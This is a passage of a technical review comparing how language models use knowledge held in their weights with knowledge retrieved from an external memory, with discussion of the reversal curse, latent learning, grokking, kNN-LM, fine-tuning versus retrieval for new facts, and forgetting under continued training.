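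The model answered reversed questions about the invented celebrities almost perfectly when the facts were in its context, but got almost none right after fine-tuning on them. Guessing among the four names would have been right 25% of the time. The fine-tuned model did worse because it always favoured names that had been answers in training. The near-zero score therefore depends partly on which wrong options the test offered, but it still gives no evidence that the model could reverse what it had learned.

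The gap was smaller for 100 comparisons between invented things, such as femp and glon, though context still did better than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also led to some correct conclusions in syllogisms, such as "all troff are yomp" from "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon". The researchers suggest that word association can produce the right conclusion for some forms of syllogism. It fails for most forms, and context did much better overall.

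A larger test used a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, with invented words in place of the real ones. After fine-tuning alone, the model got some reversals right, probably because other facts also linked the two categories. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" may also have learned that eagles have wings, which associates eagles with birds. When the only fact the documents gave about a category was the name of its parent category, the model was poor at inferring the category's other properties, and having the documents in context hardly helped.

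To improve what the weights learned, the researchers then had a model read the whole dataset in its context window, write out what followed from each document, and add these inferences to the training data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged dataset often matched or exceeded in-context learning. The original documents already implied every added sentence, so the extra computation made existing information easier to use but added none. The study covers only one language model, and the dataset's invented words may have made reading from context harder than real words would have.

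### Latent learning

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) argues that the reversal curse is one case of a broader problem. The term "latent learning" comes from experiments on rats by Blodgett in 1929 and Tolman in 1948. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored its food and water. When the experimenters later returned them to the maze hungry or thirsty, the rats went quickly to the food or water they needed. They had learned where it was when that knowledge was of no use to them. Damage to the hippocampus impairs some, but not all, forms of latent learning in animals.

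Training examples can be written as [x, t, f(x, t)], where x is an experience, such as a document or a walk through a maze, t is a task, and f(x, t) is the right answer. Another task, t′, might apply to the same experience. The researchers claim that training on t does not generally store the answer to t′ in a form the model can use once x is no longer in its context window, even if the model has learned from other material how to do t′. They give the example of a model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" and the question of whom Plato taught.

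| Text in the context window | Question | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Plato taught Aristotle. | Who did Plato teach? | Correct |
| None | Who did Plato teach? | Correct |
| Plato taught Aristotle. | Who taught Aristotle? | Correct |
| None | Who taught Aristotle? | Usually wrong |

A correct answer in the second row means the weights contain the fact. A correct answer in the third means the model can reverse a fact it is reading. A model that passes both but fails the fourth has the two abilities it needs but can't combine them. Retrieval turns the fourth case into the third by putting the sentence back into the context window.

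The researchers built four tests on this pattern. For the text tests, they trained transformers from scratch, generally with 12 layers.

The codebook test uses 4,096 codes, each replacing 40 input symbols with symbols from a set of 128. For each code, the training data contains its full definition, 64 messages encoded with it, and 64 documents that give both the definition and an encoded message. In some codes, certain symbols appear in the definition but never in a training message. Suppose a code turns a into q, b into m and c into z, and the training messages use only a and b. The model must then encode a message of only c's without the definition in context.

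The reversal test has 1,000 invented entities and 20 relations, each with an opposite. The model trains on 20,000 facts and on the reversals of all but 200 of them. The 200 withheld reversals form the test. One document in eight gives a fact together with its reversal, so the model sees many examples of reversal during training. The third test uses a larger version of the earlier hierarchy, with 1,100 entities and 64 possible answers to each question.

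The last test uses mazes again, each containing 20 objects. The agent sees only the five-by-five square of cells around it. During training, it has to go to 15 of the objects. It passes the other five many times but never has to go to them until the test. In one version, agents are trained by reinforcement learning on images of 3,072 mazes, and in the other they learn to imitate the best routes through 100 smaller mazes drawn in text characters.

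### What retrieval added

Models without retrieval scored close to zero on latent information in the codebook and reversal tests, no better than chance. They could still recite the code definitions, recall the facts in their original direction, and solve the same problems when the relevant text was in context.

For comparison, the researchers gave other models an external memory during both training and testing. Before each example, the model received three to seven past documents or episodes, including at least one with the necessary information and usually some irrelevant ones. It did not have to predict the retrieved text, so it trained on no more tokens than the model without retrieval. On the codebook and reversal tests, it did very well on latent information and still solved the ordinary problems.

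In the hierarchy, retrieval made less difference. When related entities shared many properties, even the model without retrieval inferred many reversals by association. The researchers then chose wrong answers from the same branch of the hierarchy as the right one, so that association was no longer enough to identify the right answer. Both models did worse, and retrieval's advantage became clearer but stayed small.

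In the mazes, retrieval clearly helped agents reach objects that had never been goals, but the agents still failed much more often than with familiar goals. Planning a long route from a remembered walk is harder than reading one fact from a sentence. Agents without retrieval also scored well above zero because they could find some objects by exploring. The reinforcement-learning agents retrieved old internal states instead of reprocessing past episodes. Their networks had changed since storing those states, which probably made the memories harder to use.

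The benefit of retrieval also depended on practice at using context. When the researchers removed training documents that combined a fact with its reversal, the model with retrieval got only about 12% of latent reversals right. Without comparable examples for codes, it scored about 6% on latent codes. These models had received relevant records throughout training, so access to the right record was not enough. A reinforcement-learning agent similarly failed to reach the new objects when each training episode contained only one goal, because using what it had seen earlier in the episode gave it no advantage during training. An external memory therefore helps with latent information only if the weights have learned how to use a record for a new purpose.

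Three further experiments make it unlikely that the gain came simply from processing more data:

- Models without retrieval that trained on much larger batches, and so on many more tokens, still failed the latent codebook and reversal tests.
- A model that retrieved only irrelevant documents did not learn to answer latent reversals, and its recall of ordinary facts became slightly worse.
- In the text mazes, larger batches or longer sequences made little difference, except when the sequences were very short to begin with.

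The main limitation is that the model never had to search for its records. The researchers wrote an oracle, a program that used privileged information to supply the relevant records. In the text mazes, it selected walks through the same maze in which the object was either the goal or visible. The researchers found that these walks also had to start near the agent's current position. A real agent would have to find such a walk among thousands, using a query that might have little in common with the stored record. The results therefore show how much a good search could add, but don't measure how often an ordinary search would succeed.

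The experiments also do not rule out that models can use latent information stored in their weights. An earlier study trained a model on separate documents, including one saying that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German and another saying that a company named Latent AI makes Pangolin. When prompted to respond as Latent's AI, the model could answer in German. Lampinen and colleagues reply that a chain of associations may be enough in this case, and that success rates in such studies are usually low. They leave open exactly when latent information in weights becomes usable.

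### Reasoning over facts in the weights

A model can also recover latent information from its weights by writing out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps bring stored facts into the context window, where the model can combine them. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to do this. They first fine-tuned it on 7,140 documents about each of two invented hierarchies. They then showed it a few examples of useful reasoning and rewarded correct answers to questions about the first hierarchy only.

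On syllogisms, the model did about as well as one with all the documents in context. It also did well on the second hierarchy, which it had never practised reasoning about. By contrast, adding inferences about the first hierarchy to the training data did not help with the second. Reasoning is therefore more flexible than adding training sentences, which helps only with inferences someone wrote out in advance.

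Direct reversals remained difficult. When the task was to name an invented celebrity from a description, the model learned to list names from memory, recall each one's description and check whether it matched. This works because every step uses a fact in the direction the model learned it. A model without written reasoning did not improve even with 16 attempts. The reasoning model did better, but still far worse than with the documents in context, because it sometimes never listed the right name or recalled a description wrongly. The dataset had only 120 names, and the researchers had trained the model to produce them at random so that it could list them. With a million names, such a search would be impractical, while an index could find the description directly.

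### Where weights generalise better

Some experiments favour storing knowledge in weights. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a model follows a rule or compares a new case with stored examples. Suppose each item has two features. Items AX and AW belong to one class and BW to another, and the model must classify BX. The simplest rule that fits the examples uses only the first feature and puts BX in the same class as BW. But BX shares one feature with AX and one with BW, so a model that compares whole examples should choose each class equally often.

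Transformers trained from scratch on these examples, with the classes stored in their weights, always followed the rule. Transformers that saw the examples only in context chose each class about equally often. But a language model with 70 billion weights partly followed the rule from context, while one with 1 billion compared examples. A small transformer also followed the rule from context after training on sequences that required it. How a model generalises therefore depends on its earlier training as well as on whether the examples are in its weights or its context.

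In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied whether a transformer can combine two facts stored in its weights without writing out the steps. For example, a model that has learned "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" would have to infer the year Barack's wife was born. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 random facts about each of 2,000 entities, and on some of the conclusions that follow from pairs of these facts.

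After about 14,000 training steps, the model's accuracy was over 99% on its training data but at most 9.2% on new conclusions. Its accuracy on new conclusions became almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps. Generalisation that appears long after a model has memorised its training data is called grokking.

Inspecting the network during training revealed a likely cause. At first the model memorised each conclusion separately. Later its lower layers looked up the first fact and its upper layers looked up the second. This second method takes less storage, because the network needs at most two copies of each fact instead of a separate entry for every conclusion. Standard training penalties on large weights favour this method, but only gradually.

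The same mechanism explains why the model never learned to combine 5% of the facts, even after 2 million steps. These facts were deliberately left out of every conclusion in the training data, so the model learned them only individually. The upper layers had no copy of them because training had never required one. As in the latent-learning tests, the model had learned the facts and the procedure but could not use them together. It did better on comparisons between entities, where it generalised to facts that it had seen only individually.

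Generalisation also took many examples. With 20 facts per entity, the facts that the model saw in combination lead to about 720,000 possible conclusions, and the run described above trained on about 38% of them. When the model trained on about 95%, it generalised almost as soon as it had learned the training data. As the theorem on unseen concept pairs describes, the weights learned a rule from some of the combinations and applied it to the rest. But an agent would rarely have so many worked examples about the same facts.

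Wang and colleagues also report that their small transformer reached near-perfect accuracy on a difficult reasoning task at which GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro failed badly, with or without retrieval. The small transformer had been trained specifically for the task, and the other two models are now far out of date. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what long training can achieve than of a limit on retrieval.

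### Why nearest examples help recall more than reasoning

Retrieved records do not have to go through the context window. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, introduced the nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM, which uses them to adjust the model's prediction directly. The system runs a trained model over a collection of text and stores one record for every token. The key is the model's internal vector for the preceding text, and the value is the token that came next. To predict a new token, the system finds the records with the nearest keys and gives each neighbour a share of the vote that falls with its distance from the query. It then mixes the two predictions:

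p(next token) = λ · p_neighbours + (1 − λ) · p_model

The factor λ sets how much the neighbours count. On Wikipedia text, the best value was 0.25, and the neighbours lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12 without further training. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. A model that was trained on 100 million tokens and searched 3 billion reached 13.73, compared with 15.17 for a model trained on all 3 billion. Searching text could therefore be more effective than training on it, at least for predicting the next token.

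Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, tested whether better prediction also brought better reasoning. They added stores of up to 610 million tokens to three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Perplexity fell on text similar to the store. Accuracy rose slightly on many tasks that mostly require pattern matching, such as judging whether a review is positive, but fell on most reasoning tasks. With Llama 2 and a store of Wikipedia, news and reviews, accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 14.8% to 12.1%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, the score only fell from 22.7 to 22.5. Most of the losses were similarly small, and a few scores rose, so the results show a lack of benefit more clearly than serious harm.

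The model alone correctly named Tesco as the largest supermarket chain in the UK, but using the store led to an error because it contained a similar phrase, "supermarket giant", followed by Asda. For illustration, if the model gives Tesco a probability of 0.40 and Asda 0.25, while the neighbours give Tesco 0.10 and Asda 0.80, then weighting the neighbours by λ = 0.25 gives Tesco 0.325 and Asda 0.3875, so the answer changes to Asda. The neighbours raise the probability of words that follow similar phrases, whether or not those words answer the question.

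Better search would only partly solve this. With the correct answer always among the neighbours, accuracy on OpenbookQA, a multiple-choice science test, rose from 55.8% to 95.6%. But scores rose only to 46.4 on Natural Questions and 49.9 on HotpotQA, so the system still failed on about half of these questions. This is probably because each record contributes only a vote for its next token. The record's text never enters the network, so the model can't combine it with another record or infer the reverse of the relation it states. The models in the latent-learning tests could do both because they read the records in context.

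*kNNProxy* (2026) cites evidence that kNN-LM's gains are concentrated on frequent tokens, even when the store contains many rare ones. Khandelwal and colleagues had earlier suggested instead that it was especially helpful with rare patterns, such as names and facts. Because the store is large and slow to search, *MLP Memory* (2025) and *Memory Decoder* (2025) replace it with a network trained to reproduce the neighbours' predictions.

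Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Decoder at Scale*, trained such networks with up to 6.9 billion weights and, at three sizes, added them to models of the same size. Scores rose by an average of about 2.0 percentage points on eight knowledge tests and 1.2 on seven general tests, including some of reasoning. The trained version avoids most of the harm to reasoning but still helps somewhat more with knowledge. The gains come only partly from the neighbours' predictions, because each added network is a language model that started from trained weights.

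### Which kind of generalisation each memory supports

Weights are the better choice when a new situation calls for something that many experiences have in common. The model can then apply a rule to cases that don't closely resemble any single example, as in the classification and grokking experiments. But the training tasks must have used the relevant facts in a similar way, or the model needs another way to combine them, such as written reasoning.

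An external memory is better than weights when the answer depends on a detail of one experience that didn't matter at the time, because the memory keeps the detail without anyone having to predict how the agent will use it. For example, an agent that has only ever gone to the red door can look up where it passed the blue one. But the generalisation happens in the network that reads the record. The agent has to find the right record, and the network has to read it in context rather than only count its stored answer as a vote. The network must also have already learned to use context in this way.

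## Retrieval and fine-tuning compared for teaching new facts

Researchers control how often a model sees each fact in controlled experiments, but large language models learn most of their facts from web text, where one fact may appear in 100,000 documents and another in only one. Researchers can use this variation to estimate roughly how many exposures a model needs before it can use a fact from its weights. An external memory needs to store the fact only once, provided that the search later finds the record.

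### Rare facts in ordinary training text

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer of each quiz question. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. These counts overstate how often the fact appeared in training. The researchers read one document for each of 300 questions and found that only 33% of the documents contained enough information for an answer, so ten counted documents probably include about three that state the fact.

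People who could read the relevant text did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had many relevant documents in the original training data. It hardly changed on those with few, because the first model had already done badly on them. The documents therefore caused much of the difference in accuracy between common and rare facts.

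Accuracy on rare facts improved only slowly with model size. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of its size. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ weights to match human accuracy, although another passage in the paper gives 10¹⁵. Both figures are thousands of times larger than the largest model tested, so they are not reliable forecasts. They also apply only if the training text stays the same, and later methods improved recall by changing it.

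*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) used Wikipedia page views to estimate how widely known a subject is. Its test, PopQA, has 14,000 questions generated from a public database. On the 4,000 questions about the least-viewed subjects, models with 6 billion and 20 billion weights scored 15% and 16%, and a version of the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. A model with 2.7 billion weights did better than GPT-3 when it received one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph per question.

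Retrieval also introduced errors. Across all of PopQA, adding a retrieved paragraph corrected GPT-3's answer on 17% of questions but replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 10%. The paragraph contained the right answer in 88% of the first group but only 14% of the second. GPT-3 got another 24% of questions right either way, so a system that used the paragraph only when it helped would have scored 51%, compared with 41% for one that always used it. Mallen and colleagues approximated this choice by retrieving only for less popular subjects. Their best version, which also had GPT-3 write its own background paragraph for some questions, scored 46.5%.

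These models are now old, and newer ones recall far more. But *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) still describes failures on rare and specialised knowledge as persistent, even though larger models perform better on average.

### Retrieval against a few passes of fine-tuning

An agent that learns after deployment has to add facts to a finished model, usually from far less text than the model's initial training used. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) compared fine-tuning with retrieval on three models with 7 billion weights each. They collected Wikipedia passages about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' training data ended. They then used GPT-4 to write 910 four-option multiple-choice questions about the passages.

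Fine-tuning trained the models to predict the next token of the passages, repeating the text up to five times. In a second version, the training text included ten paraphrases of each passage. For retrieval, the system searched the same passages and put up to five of them in the context window.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on passages | Fine-tuned with paraphrases | Retrieval alone | Paraphrases and retrieval |
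|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% | 52.0% |
| Orca 2 | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% | 82.6% |

Fine-tuning Mistral on each passage at most about 55 times, in different wordings, raised its accuracy by 11 percentage points, while writing the passage to the external store once raised it by 39. Fine-tuning accuracy kept rising with the number of paraphrases, so ten paraphrases were probably too few.

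The test suited retrieval well. GPT-4 had written each question from one passage in the store, so the system had to find only a single text containing the answer. Ovadia and colleagues give this match as a reason for the high scores. It doesn't make the result wrong, since an agent's questions can often be answered from one stored record. But the test doesn't measure how well retrieval handles questions whose answers are spread over several records.

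The researchers also tested five subjects from MMLU, which the models' original training had probably covered. Retrieval again beat fine-tuning, but by less, and the comparison favored retrieval because its scores came from whichever number of passages worked best on the test questions themselves. With Mistral on anatomy without worked examples, for instance, retrieval scored between 61.5% and 68.1% depending on the number of passages, and the paper's main comparison uses 68.1%. Fine-tuning scored 57.0%, so retrieval would have won with any of the numbers tested. On astronomy with five worked examples, retrieval scored between 65.8% and 72.4% and fine-tuning scored 65.1%, so using the worst-scoring number of passages would have removed nearly all of retrieval's advantage.

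### New facts learned slowly, and at a price

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured how quickly a model learns individual new facts and how learning them affects what it already knows. To find out what their model, a version of Google's PaLM 2, knew at the start, they asked it each question with ten sets of worked examples and collected 17 answers for each set. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on equally sized sets of questions and answers, varying the share of unknown facts, and tested it on questions that were not in the training data.

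The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when the model could repeat most of the known answers but only a few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes, and so 50 exposures to each fact, it could repeat them all. Repeating an answer is a low standard for learning, because the model had already seen the question in the same words.

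Longer training reduced accuracy when the facts were new. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% on the test at its best stopping point and 25.8% after 50 passes. Between those two points, its accuracy on facts that the original model had always got right fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. A model trained on such well-known facts instead still scored 98.4% on them after 50 passes, so the number of passes alone can't explain the drop.

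A simple formula fits the results from all the mixtures:

test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 K − 8.3 U

Here K is the number of known training examples that the model can answer, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the corresponding fraction for unknown examples. Suppose half the examples are unknown. When the model has learned 90% of the known half and 10% of the unknown half, K is 0.45 and U is 0.05, and the formula predicts an accuracy of 39.8%. Once the model has learned everything, K and U are both 0.5 and the predicted accuracy falls to 36.4%. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. On kinds of question absent from the training data, K and U affected accuracy in the same directions but less than half as strongly.

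One cause may be that the model uses the new answers where they don't belong. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that, after learning new facts, a model becomes more likely to produce words from the answers even in unrelated contexts. The fine-tuned model in the reversal tests similarly favoured names that had been answers in training.

Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models acquire most of their factual knowledge in initial training and that fine-tuning teaches them to use it. Their experiment supports this for fine-tuning on bare question-answer pairs. It did not include the varied restatements that had already helped in Ovadia's experiment, or general text mixed in to protect older knowledge.

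### Training on hundreds of restatements

Later work used both of these measures. In *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024), Yang, Band and colleagues started from 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 listed the people, places and ideas in each text, then wrote passages about how two or three of them were related in it. Repeating this for many combinations produced 455 million tokens, about 350 for every token of the original. The team trained Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, on this text for two passes, mixed with general web text. They then asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the original texts.

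| Model and text available | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original Llama 3, no books | 39.5% |
| Trained on the generated text, no books | 56.2% |
| Original Llama 3 with retrieval | 60.4% |
| Trained on the generated text, with retrieval | 62.6% |

Training gave 80% of the improvement that retrieval did. Training on the books alone made the model worse. Paraphrases helped much less than the same amount of text about relationships. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of generated text, so each gain of the same size took several times as much text as the last.

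The generated text states outright what the originals only imply, like the inferences that Lampinen and colleagues added to their training data. Yang, Band and colleagues show the effect with a simple model that represents a collection of texts as links between entities and assumes that training stores exactly the links in the training text. If one sentence links A to B and another links B to C, training stores both links but not the link from A to C. Each step of text generation picks two entities at random and, if a chain of links leads from one to the other, generates the direct link.

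Suppose there are 1,000 entities and each has links to two others on average. The originals contain 0.2% of the possible links. In a large network of this kind, chains of links connect a share (1 − ρ)² of the pairs, where ρ solves ρ = exp(2(ρ − 1)). This gives ρ ≈ 0.20 and a share of about 63%. Generated text can therefore raise the share of links the model has learned from 0.2% to about 63%, but no further, because nothing in the originals implies the rest. Links that lie on many chains appear early and the others take longer, which explains why progress slows. The resulting curve fits the measured accuracies closely, although treating the model as only memorising is a deliberate simplification.

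The comparison was fair to retrieval in that the top eight passages included one from the right book for 99.6% of questions. Any remaining errors came mostly from how well the 8-billion-weight model read the passages, and GPT-4 scored 86.1% when it had the whole text. But the comparison was unequal in its data. GPT-4 also generated the training text, so the trained model could benefit from inferences that a stronger reader had already made, while the store held only the original books. A test with equal data would have put the 455 million generated tokens in the store as well.

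In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model generate its own training text. For each document, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights proposes ways to study it, such as putting events on a timeline, making up quiz questions or linking a fact to related ones, then carries out each proposal to produce training text. The researchers compared this with simpler methods, generating about 4 billion words for each and training for 20,000 steps. They tested the results on SimpleWikiQA, which has 3,449 questions about obscure facts from Wikipedia, and FinanceBench, which asks about companies' financial reports.

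| Training text | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench, finding information | FinanceBench, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% | 6.0% |
| The documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% | 17.6% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading, general instructions | 63.3% | 66.2% | 26.8% |
| Active Reading, told the kind of test | 66.3% | 61.5% | 25.2% |
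| None, but the right document in context | 65.9% | 84.7% | 44.4% |

Training on varied text worked better than training on repetitive text. Lin and colleagues checked whether the Active Reading text contained the answers to more of the test questions, and found that it contained slightly fewer than the generated questions and answers did. They think Active Reading more likely succeeded because its text was less repetitive.

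On SimpleWikiQA, a model answering from its weights matched an 8-billion-weight model given the right document. This is the best result for weights in any of these comparisons, but it depends on the second model being a weak reader, which failed on a third of the questions even with the document. A 70-billion-weight model trained to follow instructions answered 90.6% correctly with the document, while a model of that size trained with Active Reading reached 77.1% without it. On FinanceBench, which needs more reasoning, models answering from their weights scored far below models given the document. The facts in SimpleWikiQA were also rare rather than new, because Wikipedia is in most models' initial training data.

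In this experiment, Lin and colleagues supplied the right document directly, without a search. They note that good retrieval systems reportedly come close to this on these tests.

The SimpleWikiQA documents are only about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When the researchers added 4 or 16 times as many other articles, accuracy on the original questions also fell substantially. Some errors mixed up related facts. For example, when asked who won a particular award in 2010, one partly trained model named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in another year. Raising the learning rate 30-fold and adding much more general text restored the lost accuracy, but the researchers can't yet explain why general text helps a model learn specific facts.

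They then applied the method to all 6 million Wikipedia articles. The resulting model, WikiExpert, still had 8 billion weights but scored 23.5% on SimpleQA, the larger test that SimpleWikiQA is drawn from. The original model scored 7.3%, and a Llama model with 405 billion weights scored 17.1%. Changing the training text therefore improved recall of rare facts more than a 50-fold increase in size did, which Kandpal's extrapolation could not have predicted. But on TriviaQA, which tests more common facts, WikiExpert scored 68.5%, well below the large model's 82.7%.

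### Learning to write training text or adapters

SEAL, a method from 2025, trains a model to write useful training text. The model reads a passage and writes several candidate texts, such as lists of what the passage implies. For each candidate, the system fine-tunes a LoRA adapter on the text, then tests what the model has learned by asking it questions about the passage without showing the passage. Candidates that lead to better answers earn a reward, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write similar texts. Training takes a lot of compute because each candidate needs a separate round of fine-tuning.

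Doc-to-LoRA (2026) learns a new document without gradient steps. A second network, trained in advance on many documents, reads the new one and produces the numbers for a LoRA adapter in a single pass, which is close to a single write into weights. As with a Cartridge, the training target is how the language model behaves with the document in its context window. Cartridges need a separate training run for each document, whereas Doc-to-LoRA needs one long period of training that covers all later documents.

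An adapter can still hold only a limited amount of information. When Xu, Hong and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to store phone-book entries in adapters for Qwen3, another model with 8 billion weights, exact recall rose from 2.3% at rank 1 to 84.8% at rank 16 and 100% at rank 64. Adapters that a network writes in one pass have the same limit, and the network may also work less well on documents unlike those it was trained on. A system that keeps a separate adapter for each document, as parametric RAG does, still has to search for the right one.

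### Multi-step questions about recent events

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, returned to the earlier comparison with questions that require combining facts. They tested three models, each with 7 billion weights, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. One set, QASC, covers school science, and the other has more than 10,000 questions about events of 2024, which could not have been in the models' initial training data.

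Researchers compared retrieval with two kinds of fine-tuning. One trained the model to predict the text of the source articles, and the other trained it on questions with their correct answers.

| Model, questions on 2024 events | Original | Trained on articles | Retrieval | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama 2 | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
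| Llama 2, instruction-tuned | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

Retrieval raised accuracy by 38 to 43 percentage points on recent events and by about 30 on school science. Training on questions and answers gave the highest accuracy on both sets, but the study's design doesn't support the conclusion that weights are the better place for new facts.

The researchers cut the event descriptions into 200-token passages, and GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote two questions about every passage. DeepSeek-R1's questions became the training set and GPT-4's became the test set. The fine-tuned model therefore trained on questions about the same passages as the test, and some training questions may have been close to test questions. It also learned to choose among options with a purpose-built output layer, while the retrieval system saw only three worked examples. Two of the three original models scored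 barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so some of the gain may come from learning how to take the test. Yang, Song and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that this kind of training can mix knowledge with test-taking patterns. Training one model on questions about different events would have separated the two.

The comparison also put plain training on the articles at a disadvantage. The researchers say they split the articles into 1,000-token pieces that overlapped by 200 tokens, but also that they limited training sequences to 300 tokens. If both settings applied, the model saw only 300 of every 800 tokens, or about 38% of the text. It also saw no paraphrases. Its weak result is therefore poor evidence against training on paraphrases.

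Retrieval also had an advantage because each question came from one short passage, so a single well-chosen record could supply all the evidence, even for answers that took several steps. The experiment did not test whether a search can collect evidence from separate documents, which is the usual difficulty with multi-step questions.

Xu, Dai and Zhang read this study and Ovadia's as evidence that the better method depends on the task. This fits the scores, but much of the difference between the studies comes from how they trained the weights. In both, training on the source text alone taught the models little, whether for at most 5 passes (Ovadia's study) or for 20 (the later one). The large gains came from training on hundreds of restatements or on similar questions.

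### Equal amounts of computation

None of these comparisons gave both methods the same amount of computation, and the difference can be large. According to the break-even formula, training twice on 455 million generated tokens takes as much computation as reading 4,000 retrieved tokens for each of about 680,000 questions. For WikiExpert, which trained on 8 trillion tokens in total, the figure is 6 billion questions. Neither figure includes the computation used to generate the training text.

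The training computation, divided among the 4,609 questions about the 265 books, would have let the original model read about 590,000 tokens per question, ignoring the extra computation for attention. That is nearly half of the whole collection, in which the average book or article had 5,000 tokens. The retrieval system could instead have used this computation to generate notes for the store, search several times or reason at length before answering.

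Combining the two methods can improve accuracy, although the evidence is mixed. With retrieval available, training on the generated text still raised accuracy on the books by 2.2 points, or about 100 questions. In Ovadia's tests on recent events, adding fine-tuning to retrieval lowered accuracy for all three models. The difference may come from the amount and variety of the training text, or from the general web text that Yang, Band and colleagues mixed in. All of these direct comparisons used models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Xu, Dai and Zhang say that their own argument for weight-based learning has not yet been tested with equal computation on a leading model.

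## Reliability under forgetting, editing, outdated records and deletion

The tests of new facts measured what a model could answer soon after learning them. A working agent may need a fact months later, when it has learned many other things and some of its knowledge is out of date. How reliable its memory is by that point depends on whether the information is still stored, whether the agent recalls it when needed, and whether someone can correct it, trace it to a source and delete it.

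### Forgetting during further training

The catastrophic interference that McCloskey and Cohen observed in a small network in 1989 also occurs in current models, but its severity depends on the training method. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce supplied answers, with on-policy reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely.

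The researchers trained a 3-billion-weight language model on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings so that they could compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning at the same accuracy on the new task. They measured the language model's forgetting with six unrelated tests, including HellaSwag, MMLU and a programming test. Scores on these tests hardly changed as reinforcement learning improved the new skill, but they fell substantially when supervised fine-tuning improved it, especially in mathematics.

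Suppose the original model gives probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 to a question's two correct answers and 0.5 to wrong answers. The smallest change that removes the errors keeps the ratio between the correct answers and raises them to 0.8 and 0.2. Reinforcement learning tends to end near this point because it trains on answers the model already gives. Supervised examples that always use the second answer push its probability from 0.1 towards 1, which is a much larger change for the same accuracy.

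Shenfeld and colleagues measured the size of this change on the new task with the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. In the small experiment, supervised fine-tuning on the correct labels closest to the original model's own answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore comes from which answers the model trains on, not from the use of rewards itself.

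These experiments taught each model a single new task. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained a model that reads images and text on five tasks in turn: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. In the table, GRPO and GSPO are established reinforcement-learning methods, and CPO is the researchers' own. The last column averages the loss in performance over the first four tasks, because no training followed the fifth that could make the model forget it.

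| Training method | Mean accuracy just after learning each task | Mean accuracy after all five tasks | Mean loss on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 28.1 points |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 13.6 points |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 17.7 points |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | 3.0 points |

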